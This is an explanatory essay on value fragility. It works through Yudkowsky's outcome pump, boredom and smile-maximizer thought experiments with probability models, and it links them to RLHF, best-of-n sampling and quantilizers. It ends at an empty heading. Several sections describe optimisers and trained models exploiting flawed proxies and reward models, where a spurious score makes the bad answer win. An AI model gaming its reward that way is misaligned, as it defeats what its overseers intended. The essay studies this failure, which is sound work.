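# The outcome pump, the future without boredom and the smile maximizer: what three thought experiments about fragile value show

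## What value fragility means and how a thought experiment can support it

**Value fragility** is the claim that a future strongly optimised for values slightly different from ours would contain almost nothing we value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named the idea in 2009. Many readers know it through three short stories in his essays.

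In one thought experiment, from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a person in a wheelchair watches a building burn with their mother inside. The person has an Outcome Pump, a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies, and sets it to increase the mother's distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her broken body high into the air, which increases her distance from the centre as specified.

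The boredom story takes up only a few lines of Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). In the story, a mind has almost all human values but lacks our dislike of repetition. It replays one superb experience throughout the space it can reach, until the end of time.

The smile maximizer began as Yudkowsky's reply to a proposal in Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). Hibbard suggested that simple machines could learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that engineers could then build what they learned into stronger machines as innate values. Yudkowsky answered that such a machine would end up tiling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, and in *Magical Categories* (2008) he defended this answer against Hibbard's objections.

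### Optimisers, proxies and base distributions

Each story contains an **optimiser**, a process that steers the world, or its own output, towards results that score high on some measure. An optimiser does not need a mind, and the Outcome Pump has none. A **utility function** assigns each possible outcome a number, which the optimiser makes as large as it can. For the pump, that number depends on a person's distance from a burning building. This distance is a **proxy**, something measurable used in place of what the user wants, as smiles are a proxy for happiness. Proxies often work well enough. Most people who end up far from a burning building, for example, got out alive. **Goodhart's law** says that a proxy tends to become a poor measure of what it stands for once something optimises it strongly.

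The result of optimisation depends greatly on its strength and starting point. The **base distribution** is the set of probabilities that different outcomes have before any optimisation. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) defines an optimiser as a process that takes a base distribution and a utility function, which scores outcomes, and moves probability towards the high-scoring outcomes, concentrating it further as the optimiser's power grows. In one version, the process multiplies the base probability of each outcome x by e^(k·g(x)), where g(x) is the outcome's score and k is the optimiser's power, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

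Their railway example shows the effect. A controller sets two switches at a junction as two trains approach. People value the outcome in which both trains run straight on at 0.9, the two outcomes in which one train turns at 0.7 and 0.4, and a crash at 0. The controller's utility function matches theirs except that it scores the crash at 1. Suppose that the crash has a base probability of 1% and the other three outcomes 33% each. The formula then gives these results:

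| Optimising power k | Probability of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.81 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.16 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

At moderate power the controller helps people, because it mostly moves probability from the poor outcomes to the good one while the crash is still rare. An engineer who stopped testing at k = 10 would report an improvement.

A similar reversal can happen with means and ends. *Complexity of value*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, describes an optimiser that cares only about happiness. With little power, it may well increase people's freedom, since freer people tend to be happier. Freedom then has **instrumental value** for the optimiser, which wants it only as a means to happiness. Happiness has **terminal value**, because the optimiser wants it for its own sake. If the same optimiser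 had much more power, it could produce happiness more efficiently by making a great many brains set to maximum happiness, and it would no longer need freedom.

### Complexity, fragility and the difficulty of aiming

When people call value fragile, they often conflate three claims: that human values are complex, that losing one part of them ruins the whole, and that it is hard to make a machine care about them.

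**Complexity of value** is the claim that human values have no short exact description. The burning building example illustrates this. Asking only for the mother to be far from the building fails, so the user must also specify her survival, her health, her state of mind and the harm the rescue does to everyone else, and the list has no obvious end. Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the essay in May 2024, objecting to readers who took it as a prediction that machines would fail to understand human values. He had meant only to show how much information a description of those values must contain.

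Arbital offers a counting argument for the view that no clever formula will shorten the description of human values. Very few strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990, because there are far fewer strings of that shorter length. This holds for strings picked at random, so whether it applies to human values depends on whether they resemble a random string. Anyone who believes that all value reduces to pleasure, as Jeremy Bentham did, will deny that they do. The argument is a reason to be suspicious of simple formulas, but it doesn't disprove any particular one.

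Fragility concerns descriptions of value that are nearly right. In Yudkowsky's illustration, which also appears on Arbital, an exact description of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, and a machine receives only 950 of them. The machine may then create none of the value, rather than 95% of it. Complexity does not imply fragility. A photograph takes millions of bytes to store but is still easily recognisable with a twentieth of its pixels missing. A telephone number is much shorter, and one wrong digit makes it useless.

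How fragile value is depends on how its parts combine. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest that they may multiply. In their toy model, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others still scores 0.034. If the parts were equal and added up instead, losing one of the five would reduce the total by a fifth. Much of the dispute over fragility is therefore about ethics, specifically whether something like variety multiplies the value of everything else or adds to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion is milder than Yudkowsky's, because they hold that a future could miss most of the value within its reach and still be wonderful in absolute terms.

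Neither of the other claims implies that aiming, or getting a machine to care about human values, is difficult. English grammar has no short exact description either, yet machines learned it from examples. Yudkowsky himself recommended learning human values in detail over any simple design in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). Complexity is therefore an argument against writing the values down. Showing that learning them will also fail requires a further argument, for instance that the examples will not contain every distinction that matters, or that a machine may learn what people value without coming to want it.

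### Yudkowsky's thesis and Carlsmith's version

*Value is Fragile* argues that a future will hold "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it have a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people judge and revise their morals. Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures and projects he could not begin to understand, but he thinks it will come about only if something that values such a galaxy works to create it.

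He adds two cases to the boredom story. In one, a mind enjoys the feelings of discovery, love and friendship without the real things. In the other, an unconscious optimiser makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though he says he does not know whether this is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value. In that essay he uses the boredom story to illustrate the thesis, and he refers readers to about three quarters of his earlier posts for the argument.

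The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later stated the idea more precisely and generally. In his version, if two agents, A and B, have slightly different values and A optimises the future extremely hard for A's values, the result will tend to be worth very little by B's. This version no longer refers to "our" values, and it makes the strength of the optimisation an explicit condition.

Carlsmith's earlier essay, *An even deeper atheism* (2024), gives a reason to take this seriously, which is a form of Goodhart's law. Two agents, A and B, may have similar utility functions that agree closely over the familiar outcomes a weak optimiser can reach. A strong optimiser searches a far larger space, where the agreement may fail. If it fails completely, B should expect no more value from the best possible outcome for A than from a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith does not regard the argument as airtight,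 because it still needs an account of when and why the agreement fails.

Carlsmith also points out that nothing in the argument restricts it to machines. By the same reasoning, two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would each find the other's ideal universe almost worthless. He expects that plenty of people would do much better than that by one another's standards. If he is right, something limits the damage that differences in values cause between humans, and a defender of the thesis has to explain why it would not do the same between humans and machines.

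Much depends here on what "slightly" means. Carlsmith, following the researcher Katja Grace, observes that Yudkowsky's examples are all rather special ways of being slightly different, since each one deletes a whole value. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) instead describes a system that values people drinking green tea a little too much. Its goals are not quite right, but that alone is no reason to expect a catastrophe, and an argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger kind of error. Under extreme optimisation even a wrong weighting can do harm, as Cross and colleagues show with a restaurant manager that cares about both the number of meals and the satisfaction of the customers. For some way of trading one against the other, the manager's best plan gives up satisfaction altogether. But that is hardly a slight error of weighting, and their theorem does not show that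 every slight error leads to disaster.

### Where the goal comes from

A **hand-coded goal** is a rule that a person has written out, such as the pump's "increase this distance". Anyone can read the rule and ask what it omits.

A **learned goal** is a goal, or a scoring rule that serves as one, produced by training on examples or feedback. The definition covers two arrangements. In the one Hibbard proposed, engineers train a scoring rule and then give it to a separate, stronger system to maximise. The modern counterpart of his happiness recogniser is the **reward model**, a network that learns to predict how people would rate an output and then scores another model during its training. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a common method in which people choose between pairs of alternatives, a network learns to predict their choices,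 and the designers derive a reward from its predictions. Nobody can inspect such a rule simply by reading it. Its mistakes are most likely where there were few training examples, and a wide enough search will find them.

In the other arrangement, the goal arises inside the trained system. Training with a reward adjusts a network so that behaviour which earned reward becomes more common. It does not copy the reward into the network as its goal, so the network may come to pursue something that merely went along with reward during training, or a jumble of things. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Carlsmith quotes, expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle with no separate part identifiable as the goal. Yudkowsky worries, in the same essay, that training corrects beliefs better than it corrects goals, because a false belief leads to visible errors in prediction,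 while a wrong goal can still recommend the right behaviour in every training case.

An argument that works for one of these arrangements may fail for another. Marklund and colleagues report that systems exploit loopholes in both hand-coded and learned objectives, that most of the known cases were benign, and that designers could typically fix the objective afterwards. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that scores outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. In their model the agent maximises the objective it receives, so the proof applies directly to the pump and to Hibbard's machine. Applying it to a goal that arose in training would first require showing that the trained system maximises an objective that definite. Yudkowsky does not explain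 how the mind without boredom got its values.

### What a story can establish

A thought experiment can show that an outcome is possible by showing that it follows from a given goal and optimiser, without assuming that the machine is stupid or malicious. It can also bring out a judgement. A reader who would have entered "distance" as the goal realises, when the gas main explodes, that they cared about something else. A story alone cannot show that its outcome is likely, because the storyteller chooses the goal, the optimiser's power and the flaw.

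Mathematical versions of the argument have the same limit. In one model, Cross and colleagues assume researchers can guarantee that a machine's utility function stays very close to the human one, except on a tiny fraction of the situations they sample. However strict the guarantee, some function satisfies it and still leads a strong enough optimiser to the worst possible state. They construct one by taking the human utility function and adding, among other changes, a thin spike at the state people like least. They point out that such a function is not natural and that they have shown only that it exists. To say how likely it is, they would need to know which functions training tends to produce. There is evidence that training favours simple ones, but how much that helps depends on how one measures simplicity.

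The mistake in the burning building story is more plausible than the one in the boredom story. A frightened person with seconds to act might ask only for their mother to be far from the building. For the boredom story, Yudkowsky describes no process that would copy nearly all of human value into a machine and leave out only the dislike of repetition.

Four questions bring the hidden assumptions of any such case into the open:

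1. What is the goal? It may be a rule that somebody wrote, a scoring rule that a network learned, or something that arose in a system during training.
2. What does the searching, and how hard? In the railway example the same flawed goal helps people at one level of power and kills them at another.
3. What is missing from the goal? The flaw may be an absent value, a wrong weighting or a mistaken idea of what counts as a smile, and these need not do equal damage.
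4. Who judges the result to be bad? Nobody would defend the exploding building, but Carlsmith has friends who see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience for ever.

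## The outcome pump and the burning building

The burning building is the easiest of the three stories to check in detail, because Yudkowsky explains how the device works. The Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless the outcome the user asked for occurs. In the first example in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the user connects the pump's sensors to a coin, asks for heads, flips the coin and sees heads. Physicists in the story hold that a future ending in a reset is inconsistent and so never happens, which means the user isn't killing earlier versions of themselves.

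The pump cannot break the laws of physics. If the user asks for something too unlikely, the time machine breaks down before the outcome occurs.

### From the wish to the explosion

The pump does not take instructions in English, so the user has to work with its 3D scanners and pattern-matching software. The user holds up a photograph of their mother's head and shoulders, and the software finds her and selects the rest of her body because it is joined to her head. The user then sets the "future function", which gives each outcome its chance of a reset, so that the chance falls as she gets further from the centre of the building. The user shouts "Get my mother out of the building!" for luck, presses Enter, and is looking around for a fire engine or a strong runner when the gas main explodes.

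The pump has a safeguard called the Emergency Regret Button. Every future function makes a reset almost certain if anyone presses the button, so the pump should avoid any outcome that upsets the user enough to reach for it. The user cannot remember ever pressing it. This time, a burning beam falls from the sky and crushes them just as they start to reach for it. The future function depends only on whether the button was pressed, so it is satisfied equally well if the user dies before pressing it or is content and has no reason to.

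Yudkowsky then has the user try to fix this by adding a rule that makes a reset almost certain whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume. This rules out the explosion, but the mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

Yudkowsky compares such repairs to the Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to word wishes so carefully that no genie could twist them. Its wish for immortality specifies how fast the wisher's body should heal and how many days in a row an illness may last. His parody for the burning building defines the mother as the woman who gave birth to the wisher and shares half their genes. It forbids exploding the building, making its walls crumble, or waiting until the fire is out and having a rescue worker carry out the body.

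### Why the patches fail

The user objects to the explosion because they foresee that it would kill their mother, but the patch forbids only the explosion and leaves every other way of killing her open. People judge whether to blow up a burning building with their mother inside when the question comes up, by considering what would follow, rather than by consulting a ready-made rule. A user who tried to enter all such judgements beforehand would need a table with an entry for every possible course of events. Yudkowsky likens this to programming a chess computer by storing a move for every position.

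Asking for the mother to be alive and well would be more sensible. That excludes both accidents, but it doesn't specify what may be sacrificed to save her. Yudkowsky asks whether the rescue would be acceptable if the family dog alerted a fireman and was then run over by a car. Most people would accept that but would prefer the dog to survive. He then asks the same about the death of a convicted murderer, the death of a murderer who is trying to save her, and the loss of every surviving copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G minor. He also asks whether the answers change if she has an illness that will kill her in eighteen months. So besides a list of good things, the function needs to include how much of one the user would give up for another, which varies with the circumstances.

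The user is also unlikely to notice what the request leaves out. A person who hears "get my mother out of the building" never thinks of blowing it up, because people discard plans with terrible results before they consciously consider them. This makes the request look safer than it is. Yudkowsky compares this to a mistake by some early biologists, who thought that selection in favour of groups with small populations would lead individuals to hold back from breeding. When experimenters imposed such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had not foreseen this because they had looked only for solutions they would have used themselves.

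Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The pump selects outcomes by the future function alone, so it may sacrifice anything the function omits. The user cannot tell in advance which of their values the pump's route will affect. Only a device with all the user's standards of judgement would be safe, and its user would not need to word a wish at all.

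This argument is weakest where it moves from what the pump may sacrifice to what it will sacrifice. Yudkowsky distinguishes three kinds of genie: those that share the wisher's standards, those for which no wish is safe, and those that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". He puts the pump in the second group. Whether it belongs there depends on how strongly it shifts the odds, and his description of the resets is exact enough to calculate that shift.

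### The reset rule as a formula

Call a complete course of events a history. Let p(x) be the chance of history x without the device, and r(x) the chance that the pump resets time if x occurs. In any one run, x occurs with chance p(x) and then survives with chance 1 − r(x). If it does not survive, time goes back to the same starting point and the pump tries again. The chance that the user ends up in history x is therefore

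p(x)(1 − r(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(x)(1 − r(x)) over all histories. Z is also the chance that a single run survives, so the pump needs 1/Z runs on average. (If resets never happen, as the story's physicists hold, the runs are only a way of calculating.)

The formula gives the right answer for Yudkowsky's second coin example, in which the reset probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails. Heads gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.01 and tails 0.5 × 0.99, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of tails, as he says.

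In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a mysterious machine spits out money and the user wants as much as possible. A payment of $10 has a reset probability of 99.999999%, and $100 has 99.99999%. The reset affects the odds between two outcomes only through the ratio of their chances of survival, however small those chances are. Here $10 survives one time in 100 million and $100 one time in 10 million, so the chance of survival rises in proportion to the payment. If the machine was initially a thousand times less likely to pay $100 than $10, the user will still get $10 about a hundred times as often. Yudkowsky writes that reset probabilities of this kind produce an outcome that tends to be as high as possible. That is true only if the chance of survival rises faster than the machine's initial chance of making larger payments falls.

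All those nines make the pump run many more times, and each run gives it another chance to break. If the pump breaks with chance f in each run, whatever else happens, and a broken pump lets time run on, the chance that it breaks before it delivers an outcome is about f/(f + Z). If the money machine always paid $10, Z would be one in 100 million, and a pump with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking in each run would nearly always break first.

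The failure rate also limits how far the pump can shift the odds, so a pump must break very rarely to blow up buildings reliably. Every run has at least a chance f of being the last, so the pump can multiply the chance of an event by at most 1/f. If it breaks once in 10,000 runs, it can raise the chance of a one-in-a-million explosion to at most one in a hundred, whatever the user enters.

Physicists have studied a rule of the same form. *Closed timelike curves via post-selection* (Lloyd et al., 2010) models a path that loops back in time as post-selection, which means keeping only the runs of an experiment that end in a chosen result. In this model, contradictory histories, such as one in which a traveller kills their own grandfather, have zero probability. Lloyd's group simulated such a loop in the laboratory and reported that the results agreed with their theory. The experimenters discarded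 failed runs without changing what happened in them, so the simulation reproduced the pump's statistics but not its power to rescue anyone. Their theory also differs physically from the leading account of time loops, by the physicist David Deutsch, so it is only one view of how a real time machine would behave.

### A worked example

Yudkowsky gives no numbers for the fire, so the ones here are invented. Without the pump, the mother has a 20% chance of being rescued and ending up 50 metres from the centre of the building, and a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion throwing her 200 metres. Otherwise she stays inside, 5 metres from the centre.

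Suppose first that a history's chance of survival rises in proportion to distance, as it does with dollars in the money example. Rescue gets a weight of 0.2 × 50 = 10 and the explosion gets 0.000001 × 200 = 0.0002, so rescue is 50,000 times as likely.

Now suppose that the chance of survival rises with e^(distance/10), so that every extra 10 metres multiplies it by about 2.7. Rescue has a weight of 0.2 × e^5, or about 30, and the explosion has a weight of 0.000001 × e^20, or about 485. The explosion is therefore about 16 times as likely as rescue. The user has asked for greater distance, as before, and has changed only how steeply the reward for it rises. The next table adds other settings and the chance that she stays inside.

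| Weight given to distance d | Stays inside | Rescue | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pump | 80% | 20% | 0.0001% |
| d | 29% | 71% | 0.001% |
| e^(d/20) | 29% | 70% | 0.6% |
| e^(d/15) | 15% | 76% | 8% |
| e^(d/10) | 0.3% | 6% | 94% |
| e^(d/5) | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

The exponential rows use the same formula as the railway example of Cross and colleagues, with distance as the score. In the essay, Yudkowsky says only that the reset probability falls as the distance grows, which is true of every row except the first. The essay's ending therefore depends on the unstated assumption that the reward for distance rises steeply enough to outweigh the rarity of explosions.

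The Regret Button works better in this calculation than in the story. Suppose that after one explosion in a thousand, something stops the user from pressing it. The button then cuts the explosion's weight to a thousandth. With e^(d/10), rescue is now favored by about 60 to 1. With e^(d/5), the explosion is still favored by about 50,000 to 1, and in nearly every explosion that isn't reset, a beam or something like it has stopped the user from pressing the button. Because the button reduces the explosion's weight by a fixed factor, a steep enough function can always outweigh it.

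The broken neck is harder to explain by the distance function. A fall leaves the mother close to the wall, say 15 metres from the centre. If the chance of a fall is 0.05 before weighting, e^(d/10) makes rescue about 130 times as likely as a fall. A still steeper function would favour some other rare event that throws her a long distance. The fall makes more sense if the user asked only for her to be outside the building. A fall and a rescue would then get equal weight, and the fall would happen in one case out of five. That would be an ordinary proxy failure without extreme optimisation.

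### Are only improbable wishes dangerous?

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, objected to the essay, arguing that firefighters get people out of burning buildings far more often than explosions do, so the pump will produce an explosion only if the future function scores it much higher than a rescue. He thinks Yudkowsky missed this because the essay predates quantilizers, systems that limit how far they depart from ordinary behaviour.

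Kwa contrasted two wishes. If the user demands that the mother be more than 100 metres away within five seconds, and sets a 99.9999% probability of a reset for any other outcome, the result may well be something as strange as an explosion. If the user allows twenty minutes and sets the reset probability at 99.9%, the pump probably saves her. He concluded that a wish is unsafe only if its outcome was very unlikely to begin with.

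The formula supports Kwa's claim. No history can have more than a 100% chance of surviving, so the pump can multiply the chance of any event by at most 1/Z. If the user asks for an outcome that already has a 0.2 chance, Z is at least 0.2 and nothing becomes more than five times as likely. An explosion with a one-in-a-million chance rises to at most five in a million. With e^(d/10), scaled so that a history with a distance of 200 metres always survives, Z is about one in a million, and the pump can make an explosion nearly a million times as likely. Kwa's claim therefore also covers wishes for as much as possible of something, if "improbable" means that Z is small.

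There are two limits to how much this helps the user. First, a probable wish can still go wrong in ordinary ways, such as the fall from the window, because the pump doesn't change the relative probabilities of the outcomes that satisfy the wish. Second, people are most likely to use the pump when ordinary help is unlikely. If the nearest fire station is hours away and the chance of a rescue is one in ten million, even the modest wish that she be outside the building produces the explosion ten times as often as the rescue.

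### Where the base distribution comes from

These calculations all depend on p(x), the base distribution. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay, disputed Kwa's view of it. He first argued that the essay concerns a genie that tries to subvert wishes, since the Wish Project assumes a malicious one. Kwa and others answered that the pump has no mind and cannot be malicious, because it only reruns time until a history survives. Habryka accepted this and turned to a different problem.

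If the laws of physics fixed everything, every reset would lead to the same history and the pump could do nothing. Something has to vary between runs, and Habryka took this to be quantum chance. Then p(x) is the physical probability of a history, given the exact state of the world when the user presses Enter. This can be very different from the user's own estimate. A user may put the chance of a rescue at 0.2 only because they don't know where the fire engine is. If it is on the other side of town, rerunning the next minute will not bring it to the building.

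Habryka guessed that the pump would tend to produce whatever outcome needed the smallest displacement of particles. This would favour a chain reaction that starts from a slight, local rise in temperature, and strongly disfavour a fire brigade that arrives five minutes early. Kwa agreed that the probabilities don't come from the user's expectations, but he thought his objection still held unless the building was already practically certain to kill the mother. Other readers questioned whether small displacements favour explosions at all. A tiny disturbance in a firefighter's brain might change a decision, and one in the pump's sensors might make them register a distance that nobody had travelled. Habryka thought brains have enough redundancy to absorb such disturbances. He still expected something close to Yudkowsky's ending but said he couldn't prove it.

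Part of this disagreement is about how quickly quantum randomness affects events large enough for people to care about. In *Will quantum randomness affect the 2028 election?* (2024), Kwa asked other readers whether it contributes more than 0.1% of uncertainty to an election four years away. He thought it does, because a disturbance in the weather doubles about every four days. Habryka thought large-scale patterns would let an all-knowing forecaster do better than that. George W. Bush won the 2000 election by 537 votes in Florida, and one reader estimated that two inches of rain in one strongly Republican county would have moved the margin by 634 votes towards Al Gore. Most who answered sided with Kwa.

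Kwa's argument about the election is strong, but it doesn't apply to the fire, because a disturbance in the weather that doubles every four days grows by only about a quarter of one per cent in twenty minutes. To change the outcome of the fire, the pump needs a process that amplifies small random differences much faster.

Small differences can grow quickly in a gas. In *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?* (2024), Kwa imagined a one-metre cube of argon in which someone moves a single atom by a ten-billionth of a metre. One reader estimated that collisions would magnify the difference to the size of the box within about a tenth of a second. Kwa and Habryka still disagreed about whether a forecaster could say which half of the box would hold more atoms after 20 seconds. Kwa expected the forecaster to do no better than guessing, while Habryka expected more than 99.999% accuracy.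 They discussed whether faint sound waves in the box might last long enough to carry the information, but the thread did not settle the question. Even if Kwa is right, it would take much more than scrambled atoms in a pipe to produce a leak and a spark.

Human movement may vary enough as well. In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012), the physicists Andreas Albrecht and Daniel Phillips trace the randomness of a coin flip to the nerve signals that trigger it. The timing of these signals is uncertain by about a millisecond, because molecules in the nerve cells jostle in the surrounding fluid. They argue that this jostling is quantum in origin, so a coin flip amounts to a quantum measurement. They offer only a plausibility argument, however, and admit to leaving out significant factors. If they are right, Yudkowsky's coin examples work as he describes. A difference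 of a millisecond might also determine whether a woman at a window keeps her grip on the ledge, but it would not bring a firefighter who is still five minutes away.

Part of Yudkowsky's text does not fit the quantum reading. He remarks that a powerful enough pump might have aliens turn up nearby at the right moment. One reader pointed out that the aliens would have had to set out long before the user pressed Enter, so rerunning the last few minutes could not account for them. On this reader's interpretation, the pump is magic and uses the probabilities that the user ought to assign on the evidence they have. The chance of a rescue would then be about what a sensible person expects, which favours Kwa.

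The limit of 1/Z holds on either reading, because it does not depend on where p(x) comes from. Yudkowsky's claim that no wish is safe is therefore too strong as a claim about the pump. Plenty of wishes would leave the mother about as safe as an ordinary rescue does, or safer. But Habryka's point makes this much less reassuring, because a user who does not know p(x) does not know Z either, and so cannot tell from their own sense of what is likely whether a wish is mild. Users could protect themselves by capping the reset probability. If it never exceeds 90%, every run has at least a one-in-ten chance of surviving, and no event can become more than ten times as likely. However, the pump will then often fail to save the mother when a rescue is unlikely.

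One participant also concluded from the physical reading that a machine drawing on a bizarre distribution will give bizarre results, and that the fault lies in the machine whatever the wish. Habryka replied that physics is itself a bizarre and inhuman distribution. Both can be right, because the explosion needs both a goal that leaves out the mother's life and a device that makes explosions likely enough to matter. A user who could specify her survival correctly would avoid this explosion even with the worst base distribution.

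### What the story was meant to show

None of this affects the claim Yudkowsky says he was making. In a note of May 2024, he rejects the reading of the essay as a prediction about what machines can understand. He points out that the story isn't about an AI, and writes that he would have used one as the example if he had wanted to show what AIs cannot do. His subject was the length of the shortest program that would reproduce all the judgements a person would make, which he argues in the essay is finite but large. He says this length matters to a larger argument because it bears on what people would have to get a superintelligence to want.

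The 2007 text supports him on the main point. The pump understands nothing, so the user has to supply every distinction, and the story shows how many there are. But readers had some reason to connect the story with what machines can understand. *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 retelling by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, recommends the Outcome Pump as a more accurate picture of advanced AI than an efficient butler. It adds that a mind with a different architecture from ours "wouldn't know what not to do". That phrase could describe a machine that fails to grasp human values or one that grasps them but doesn't share them, and the 2024 note separates the two.

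How much the complexity of values adds to the larger argument is open to dispute, even apart from the debate over whether GPT-4 weakens it. Suppose engineers had no control over a machine's goal and it came out like a random string of bits. Their chance of getting one particular 20-bit goal would be about one in a million, so they would almost certainly miss a simple goal too. Complexity makes a practical difference when engineers have enough control to give a machine a goal with a short description but not one with a long description. The pump's user is in that position, because the scanners and software let them enter little more than a body, a building and a distance.

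## Sampling and reinforcement learning that work like an outcome pump

Throwing away a language model's answer and generating another is a practical equivalent of the outcome pump's impossible time reset. Several common ways of steering language models amount to this, and their results follow the pump's formula, with the model's possible answers in place of physical histories.

The simplest case is a filter. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear. If an answer contains a curse, the system discards it and generates another. Curses never appear, and the other answers keep their relative probabilities. This is an outcome pump with a reset probability of 100% for answers that contain a curse and zero for all others.

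### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers adjust a language model so that its answers score higher with a reward model. In the classic method, they subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model.

The penalty uses the **KL divergence**, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Let p(x) be the chance that the starting model gives answer x, and π(x) the chance that the trained model gives it. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(x)/p(x)) over the trained model's answers, and it is zero only if nothing has changed. If R(x) is the reward for answer x, training tries to maximise

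average R(x) − β × (KL divergence of π from p),

where β sets the price of drifting. To find the best π, define

w(x) = p(x)e^(R(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives R(x) = β(log w(x) − log p(x) + log Z). With this in place of R(x), the terms in log p(x) cancel, and the quantity to maximise becomes

β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from w).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, so the trained model is optimal when it matches w exactly.

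The pump's result was p(x)(1 − r(x))/Z, where r(x) was the reset probability. The two formulas agree if an answer's chance of survival, 1 − r(x), is e^((R(x) − M)/β), where M is the highest possible reward. An engineer could therefore get the same result without training by generating answers from the starting model and keeping each one with that probability. This could take an enormous number of attempts, which training avoids.

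Raising an answer's reward by β multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7. In the calculations for the burning building, β was the divisor for the distance, in metres, and the explosion became the dominant outcome as β fell from 15 to 10. The trained model hardly differs from the starting model when β is large, and it gives almost only the highest-scoring answers when β is very small. Training with no penalty would also lead to the highest-scoring answers if it optimized perfectly.

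Real training only approximates w, because engineers stop early and a network may be unable to represent the ideal probabilities.

### Best-of-n and quantilizers

In **best-of-n sampling**, a model writes n answers to the same question and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Let F(x) be the chance that a random answer from the starting model scores lower than x. Ignoring ties, the chance that x wins is

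n × p(x) × F(x)^(n−1),

because any of the n answers could be x and the other n − 1 must all score lower. This is the pump's formula again, with F(x)^(n−1) as the chance of survival and 1/n as Z.

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it would be in a single sample, a limit that *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses in its proofs. The limit holds however inaccurate the reward model is, because an answer can be chosen only if it is among the n that the language model generated.

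Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a system around such a limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this system, a **quantilizer**, which starts from a base distribution of actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. In the pump's terms, every action in the top fraction survives and no other does, so Z equals q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

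So if actions can do harm that the utility function leaves out, and this harm is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The limit is 10 times for a quantilizer that picks from the top 10%, and 100 times for the top 1%. Taylor also proved that quantilizing gets the most utility possible for a given limit on how far any action's probability may rise. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) sets out this result.

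An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that the three methods can all go wrong in the same way. A model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. The true quality of these answers is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. The spurious score is 1 for the bad answer and 0 for the others, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

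| Method | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| Penalised training, β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| Penalised training, β = 0.02 | 14% | almost 0% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Best of 10 | 82% | 0.1% | 18% | 0.81 |
| Best of 100 | 13% | almost 0% | 87% | 0.47 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

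Like the railway controller, each method helps in moderation and does harm when it selects too strongly. The methods differ in how tightly an engineer can limit the risk beforehand. An engineer who knows only that the model starts with a 2% chance of giving the bad answer can be sure that best of 10 will not raise it above 20%. Penalised training has a much looser limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it can multiply an answer's chance by up to e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and a 22-digit number for β = 0.02.

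Limits of this kind also weaken when a system makes many choices in a row. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of ten actions up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Quantilizing whole plans instead of single steps would restore the limit, but the engineer would then need a good base distribution of plans.

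### Over-optimised reward models

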